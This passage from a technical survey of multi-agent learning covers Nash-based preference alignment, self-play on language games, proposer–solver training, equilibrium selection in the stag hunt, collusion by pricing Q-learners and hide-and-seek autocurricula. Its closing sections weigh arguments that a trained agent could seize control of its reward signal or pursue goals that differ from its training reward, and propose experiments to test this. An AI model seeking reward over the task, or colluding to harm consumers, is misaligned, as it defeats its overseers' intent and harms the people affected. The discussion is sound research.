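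Adding a second pull, towards the policy from the previous stage of training, removes the need for a strong pull towards the reference policy. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous stage's policy with a slowly moving average of the model's past weights.

Tiapkin and colleagues measured exploitability in a synthetic preference game, averaged over 25 runs with neural networks. Exploitability didn't fall steadily for any of the existing methods they compared, including Zhou and colleagues' method and Nash-MD. One method, which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, diverged. Tiapkin and colleagues take these results as evidence that strong regularization is necessary, though they say this requirement could be an artefact of their proof.

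The only results reported for Nash Prox on language models are win rates. A larger language model preferred Nash Prox in 53% of comparisons with one other online method and 56% with another. The comparisons omit Nash-MD and the method of Zhou and colleagues because each configuration would have taken around 1,000 GPU-hours.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids training a network to equilibrium. For each prompt, the method samples $N$ responses from the reference model, compares them with each other, and computes an approximate equilibrium among them. With 16 responses there are only 120 pairs, so the theory for tabular games applies directly. However, every prompt requires this extra computation, and the error still depends on the accuracy of the preference model.

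### Zero-sum language games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. One network plays both sides, and its prompt specifies its role. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. The only reward comes at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

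As in COMA, a baseline can reduce the noise in the policy gradient, but a single baseline for both roles would be useless here, because the two players' rewards always average to zero. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and role $p$. After each game with result $R_p$, they compute

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow\alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p},$$

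and use $A_{G,p}$ as the advantage. Suppose the first player wins 80% of games and loses the rest, so its average result is 0.6. With a baseline of 0.6, a win counts as 0.4 and a loss as −1.6. The average squared advantage falls from 1 to 0.64.

Without separate baselines, the written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing during training, and the average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With them, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline without separate baselines to noisy gradients. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show how much of the noise came from the changing opponent, since a policy gradient without a good baseline is also noisy in single-agent training. *Stratagem* (2026), a later method for self-play on games, presents these baselines as background.

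The reported gains are averages over eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The comparison models learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
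| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The two models that already had instruction or reasoning training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Much of the larger gain in base models may therefore come from learning to use abilities they already had. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games, so the benefit hardly depended on the variety of games.

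Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Training against two fixed language models helped at first, but the gains levelled off once the learner had found ways to exploit those models. Self-play improved reasoning more than training against fixed opponents did.

Liu and colleagues also compared win rates during training. One learner's win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 51% and 52%. They interpret the rise as exploitation of the fixed opponent and the steady rate as continued learning. But a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a recent copy, so the benchmark gains are much better evidence of progress.

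They are not evidence of equilibrium, however. A single hand of Kuhn poker is small enough for a computer to calculate a policy's exploitability exactly, so it would be an easy test of whether language-game self-play converges.

### Proposers and solvers

Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, train a proposer to write tasks and a solver to attempt them. Liu and colleagues describe the tasks in Absolute Zero as coding tasks that the solver answers in a single turn.

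The solver can receive 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but the proposer's reward is harder to choose. Let $p$ be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If the proposer received $1-p$, the game would be constant-sum and the proposer would do best by writing impossible tasks. If it received $p$, it would write trivial ones. Neither kind of task teaches the solver anything, because when all the attempts succeed or all fail, none does better than the average, and a policy gradient that compares them has nothing to reinforce.

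One solution is to give the proposer a reward of $1-p$, where $p$ is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, but no reward if every attempt fails. If the solver makes eight independent attempts, each with probability $q$ of success, the proposer's expected reward is $(1-q)-(1-q)^8$, which is highest when $q$ is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the best $q$ falls to about 0.06, so the number of attempts largely determines how hard the tasks become.

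One self-play rule gives the task proposer a reward of $1-|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. This reward is highest at $p = ½$, so the proposer and solver both gain from easier tasks when $p$ is below ½, but their interests conflict when it is above ½. The game is therefore general-sum, and the convergence proofs for preference games, which are constant-sum, don't apply.

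Even if such training converges, the solver may stop learning. Suppose the proposer asks whether a cryptographic hash of some number is odd or even. A program can check the answer, but a solver without tools can only guess, so it succeeds about half the time. The proposer gets the highest possible reward and the solver can't do better, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yorulmaz and colleagues' algorithm for general-sum games approaches equilibria of this kind, so their guarantee wouldn't stop this from happening.

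Training can also drift toward wrong answers if nothing outside the models checks them. Suppose the developer samples many answers from the solver and treats the most common one as correct. If the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, training will usually reward the wrong one. The mistake then becomes more common, and the measured success rate rises.

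These calculations show what can go wrong under these rewards, but not how often it does in real training runs. Developers can look for both problems by testing the solver on independently checked tasks that the proposer didn't write. Testing it on tasks saved from earlier proposers would also show whether it has lost abilities.

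## What training selects when no fixed optimal policy exists

In a game with several equilibria, even training that converges can end in very different places.

### Which games have an optimum

Two-agent zero-sum games have a fixed standard in the maximin policy, and common-payoff games have one in the best joint policy.

General-sum games usually have no fixed optimal policy, because the best policy depends on the policies the other agents learn. Shoham and colleagues note that game theorists traditionally consider the idea of an optimal strategy meaningless in these games and use best responses instead. An exception is the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the other agent does.

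The stag hunt is a more typical case, with one equilibrium where both players hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. Suppose each player earns 4 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other does. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag earns $4q$ on average, so it is better than hunting hare only when $q$ is above 3/4. Hunting hare is the maximin choice because it guarantees 3, but it is a mistake with a partner who reliably hunts stag.

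### Starting points, speeds and partners

Suppose the hunters start with probabilities $p$ and $q$ of hunting stag, and each follows the gradient of its own payoff. The first hunter's gradient is $4q-3$ and the second's is $4p-3$. They end up always hunting stag if both start above 3/4, and always hunting hare if both start below it.

When the hunters start on opposite sides of 75%, their learning speeds can decide the outcome. Suppose the first hunter starts at 85% and the second at 60%. The slopes are then −0.6 and 0.4, so the first hunts stag less often and the second more often. At equal speeds, the first drops below 75% when the second has reached only 64%, and both finish at hare. If the second learns four times as fast, it passes 75% while the first is still at 82%, and both finish at stag.

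Exploration favours hare. If a committed stag hunter acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$, it hunts stag with probability $1-\varepsilon/2$, so its partner does better hunting hare once $\varepsilon$ exceeds ½. However much a committed hare hunter explores, its partner never does better hunting stag. As in the climbing game, random play early in training also pushes agents towards the safer action, here hare, because stag then earns only 2 on average.

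The training population matters in the same way. If an agent meets many partners and 80% of them hunt stag, stag is its best choice. If the engineer then adds enough hare hunters to lower that share to 70%, hare becomes the best choice, although the rules and rewards haven't changed.

### Noise and the safer equilibrium

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Young published a related analysis the same year. In games with two actions and two such equilibria, rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, whose action is the better reply to a partner choosing at random. In this stag hunt, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which everyone hunts hare.

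The reason is that leaving stag takes fewer simultaneous mistakes than leaving hare. Suppose 20 hunters all play each other in every period. Each picks the best reply to the others' last choices, but with probability 1% does the opposite. If all are hunting stag and five switch by mistake, each of the other 15 sees only 14 stag hunters among its 19 partners, which is below the 3/4 needed to make stag the best reply. Those 15 move to hare, and the other five soon follow. Getting back to stag takes 16 simultaneous mistakes. The group therefore leaves stag after about 730,000 periods on average, but would take more than $10^{28}$ periods to leave hare.

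The prediction applies to the very long run. With 100 hunters, even the easier switch needs 25 simultaneous mistakes and takes around $10^{27}$ periods. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) recounts Ellison's 1993 observation that such waits can be extremely long. In a training run of realistic length, a large population would probably stay at whichever equilibrium it reached first.

The result also depends on how the mistake rate differs between equilibria. Bergin and Lipman (1996) object in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that agents have little reason to experiment when they already earn the highest possible payoff. In the group of 20, suppose the mistake rate is $\varepsilon$ near the hare equilibrium but $\varepsilon^a$ near the stag equilibrium. The probability of leaving stag is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{5a}$, and the probability of leaving hare is proportional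 to $\varepsilon^{16}$. If $a$ is above 3.2, the group spends almost all its time at stag when $\varepsilon$ is small. Halving the mistake rate near stag wouldn't have this effect, because the two mistake rates would still shrink in proportion.

Bergin and Lipman prove that suitable noise rates can select any long-run outcome of the noiseless process. Garrido-Merchán lists selecting the risk-dominant equilibrium as a way independent learning departs from central planning, but this selection depends on how the agents explore. Bergin and Lipman's noise rates stay constant over time, whereas engineers usually reduce exploration as training proceeds.

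### Pricing by independent Q-learners

Firms that set prices repeatedly face a similar choice between equilibria. In a single round, the incentive to undercut each other would push prices down to a competitive level. Over many rounds, they can sustain higher prices if each expects a price cut to provoke retaliation.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether two independent Q-learners would find such an arrangement. In each period, each learner chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, giving 225 states. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, ending each session when neither learner's greedy policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

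The profit gain is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. It averaged between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, and 85% in the main experiment. With three firms it was 64%, and with four it was 56%. In the main experiment, the two firms settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, their prices cycled.

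Calvano and colleagues then forced one learner to cut its price for one period. Both learners had been charging 1.78. The rival typically responded by lowering its price to about 1.54, and both returned to the old price within several periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Learners that heavily discounted future profits, or had no memory of past prices, set almost competitive prices. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the learners had learned genuine collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high.

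Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices but reject this explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs, then froze the policies and tested them. A forced price increase provoked the same kind of price war as a cut, as Epivent and Lambin had found. In 89% of pairs, all 225 states led back to the same price or cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of random Q-tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly.

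The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest:

| Measurement | Calvano and colleagues | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached between competition (0) and monopoly (1) | 0.85, measured in profits | 0.67, measured in prices |
| One-period price cut is unprofitable | Over 95% of cases | 92% of pairs |
| Every state leads back to the long-run prices | 92% of sessions | 89% of pairs |
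| Both learners play a best response | About half of sessions | 1 pair in 1,024 |

A return from every state is compatible with either account, since a firm could restart cooperation after punishing any departure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may respond to price increases too. More importantly, they computed each learner's best possible plan against its frozen partner, which would raise discounted profits by 17.5% on average (last row). A learner could gain by deviating, but only with a longer plan than a single price cut. On this account, prices stay high because the learners stop exploring before they find such plans.

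That row is also the hardest to reconcile. Calvano and colleagues describe their test as a comparison with best responses, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe it checked only one-step improvements. The two studies also used different training procedures. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs using the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan was still 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to settle the question.

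Other recent work supports parts of both accounts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learners' high prices persist and a lower bound on the probability that those prices emerge. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms, in some runs, learn collusive prices that are mutual best responses, and do so much faster than Calvano and colleagues' learners. Algorithms can therefore learn genuine collusion in this kind of market, even if the original Q-learners did not.

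But small changes to training can remove much of the collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports a study in which Q-learners that explored enough didn't collude at all. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that collusion also broke down when exploration favoured low prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso divided the same price range into 200 prices instead of 15, with the same training time, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. They also found that frozen learners lost 80% of their coordination when paired with partners from other runs, so the high prices depended on the particular pair.

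It is unclear how far these simulations describe real markets, since *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly when only one station did.

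### Successive strategies in hide-and-seek

The outcome can also depend on when training stops. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes teams of hiders and seekers trained by self-play in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if any was visible, and the seekers earned the opposite.

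At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Much later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers hadn't anticipated. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well.

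Each new strategy worked well against the opponents at that stage of training. The game was zero-sum between the teams, so the seekers' success with ramps showed only that their policy beat hiders who hadn't yet learned to lock the ramps, not that it was optimal. Stopping training at that point would have produced different seekers than continuing it.

### From convergence theorems to reward maximization

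Some arguments about advanced AI also rely on convergence. According to these arguments, reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the highest reward, so a sufficiently well-trained agent will do whatever brings it the most reward. It would therefore take control of the reward signal if that brought more reward than doing its task.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects this inference. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The convergence theorems require an agent to try every action in every state. A real robot that did so would soon destroy itself, and a sensible one wouldn't experiment with its own reward signal. The theorems therefore don't show that such a robot would learn to take control of that signal.

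Turner argues that training selects for whatever accompanies reward as much as for reward itself. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red objects. He is responding to the common argument that training still selects agents that earn high reward, and he adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness itself.

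Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and says he hadn't analyzed agents that start from a pretrained language model. Such a model's pretraining data already includes text about reward, so later training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

The original argument also assumes a fixed decision process. Even an agent that explores forever needs one to converge to a single optimal policy, and co-learners that keep changing take it away. In the stag hunt, the policy with the highest reward depends on whether the partner hunts stag or hare, and the partner is still learning. This objection is weaker where a game has an optimum or the partners have stopped changing.

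The objection also concerns only an agent's behavior, while the dispute is about its goals. A Q-learner that always shows heads against a machine biased towards heads plays optimally without having any concept of reward. An agent could also care only about reward and still choose badly because it misjudges its opponents. Failure to converge therefore undermines one argument that training produces reward-seeking agents, but it isn't evidence that training won't produce them.

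### Why changing opponents might favour planning

Changing opponents may make agents more goal-directed. A fixed habit stops working when opponents change, so training may favour policies that work out how to respond during an episode.

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the stag hunt with each partner, and half the partners always hunt stag while the other half always hunt hare. Always hunting hare earns 30 per partner, and always hunting stag earns 20 on average. An agent that hunts hare in the first round and then copies its partner earns 39 with a stag hunter and 30 with a hare hunter, or 34.5 on average. This adaptive policy remains the best of the three even if the mix of partners keeps shifting, as long as there are some stag hunters and they make up less than about 97% of partners.

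Hubinger et al. (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that varied environments favour models that search for good actions, because search can handle situations that learned habits don't cover. They warn that the goal guiding this search may differ from the training reward. Turner concedes that training on a broad range of tasks may strengthen reasoning about reward, because this reasoning is useful in all of them, while each task-specific habit is useful in only a few. Training against varied opponents could have the same effect.

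There is some recent evidence for adaptation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained sequence models, which base their actions on the history of play, against diverse co-players. The models learned to find good responses within an episode, without any change to their weights.

But adaptation doesn't require planning. The stag hunter that copies its partner needs one bit of memory and no representation of a goal. An agent that does plan may be trying to catch stags, win games or obtain reward. Changing opponents are therefore a stronger reason to expect adaptive agents than to expect agents that pursue reward itself.

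### Experiments that could separate the arguments

One could train three groups of identical networks, the first against one frozen opponent, the second against a varied set of frozen opponents, and the third against opponents that keep learning. The second group controls for variety, because learning opponents are also more varied than a single frozen one. If the second and third groups turned out the same, variety would explain any difference from the first.

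After training, the experimenter would freeze the weights and introduce unfamiliar opponents. Agents that adapt should improve during an episode. To test for planning, the experimenter could change the payoffs, provided the agents can see them and have trained with several versions of the game. Suppose a partner hunts stag 60% of the time, so that hunting stag earns 2.4 on average. Hare is then the better choice if it is worth 3, but not if it is worth 2. An agent that weighs the consequences should change its choice when the payoff changes, while one that copies its partner's last move would behave as before.

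A third test would separate reward from the task, using Turner's definition. The agent would choose between triggering the reward signal without catching anything and catching a stag for no reward. If agents trained with changing opponents chose the signal more often than the other groups across many tasks, that would support the claim that such training favours reward-seeking. If they adapted and planned better but still chose the stag, that would support Turner's view.

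The pricing experiments include a simple version of the adaptation test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their frozen learners with a rival that kept its price high until it was undercut, then priced competitively forever. Within four periods, 77% of the learners had undercut it, permanently ending the high prices. Training with a changing partner hadn't made these learners adaptive, but each could remember only one period and had met only one partner. Networks with longer memories, trained against more varied opponents, would provide a fairer test.
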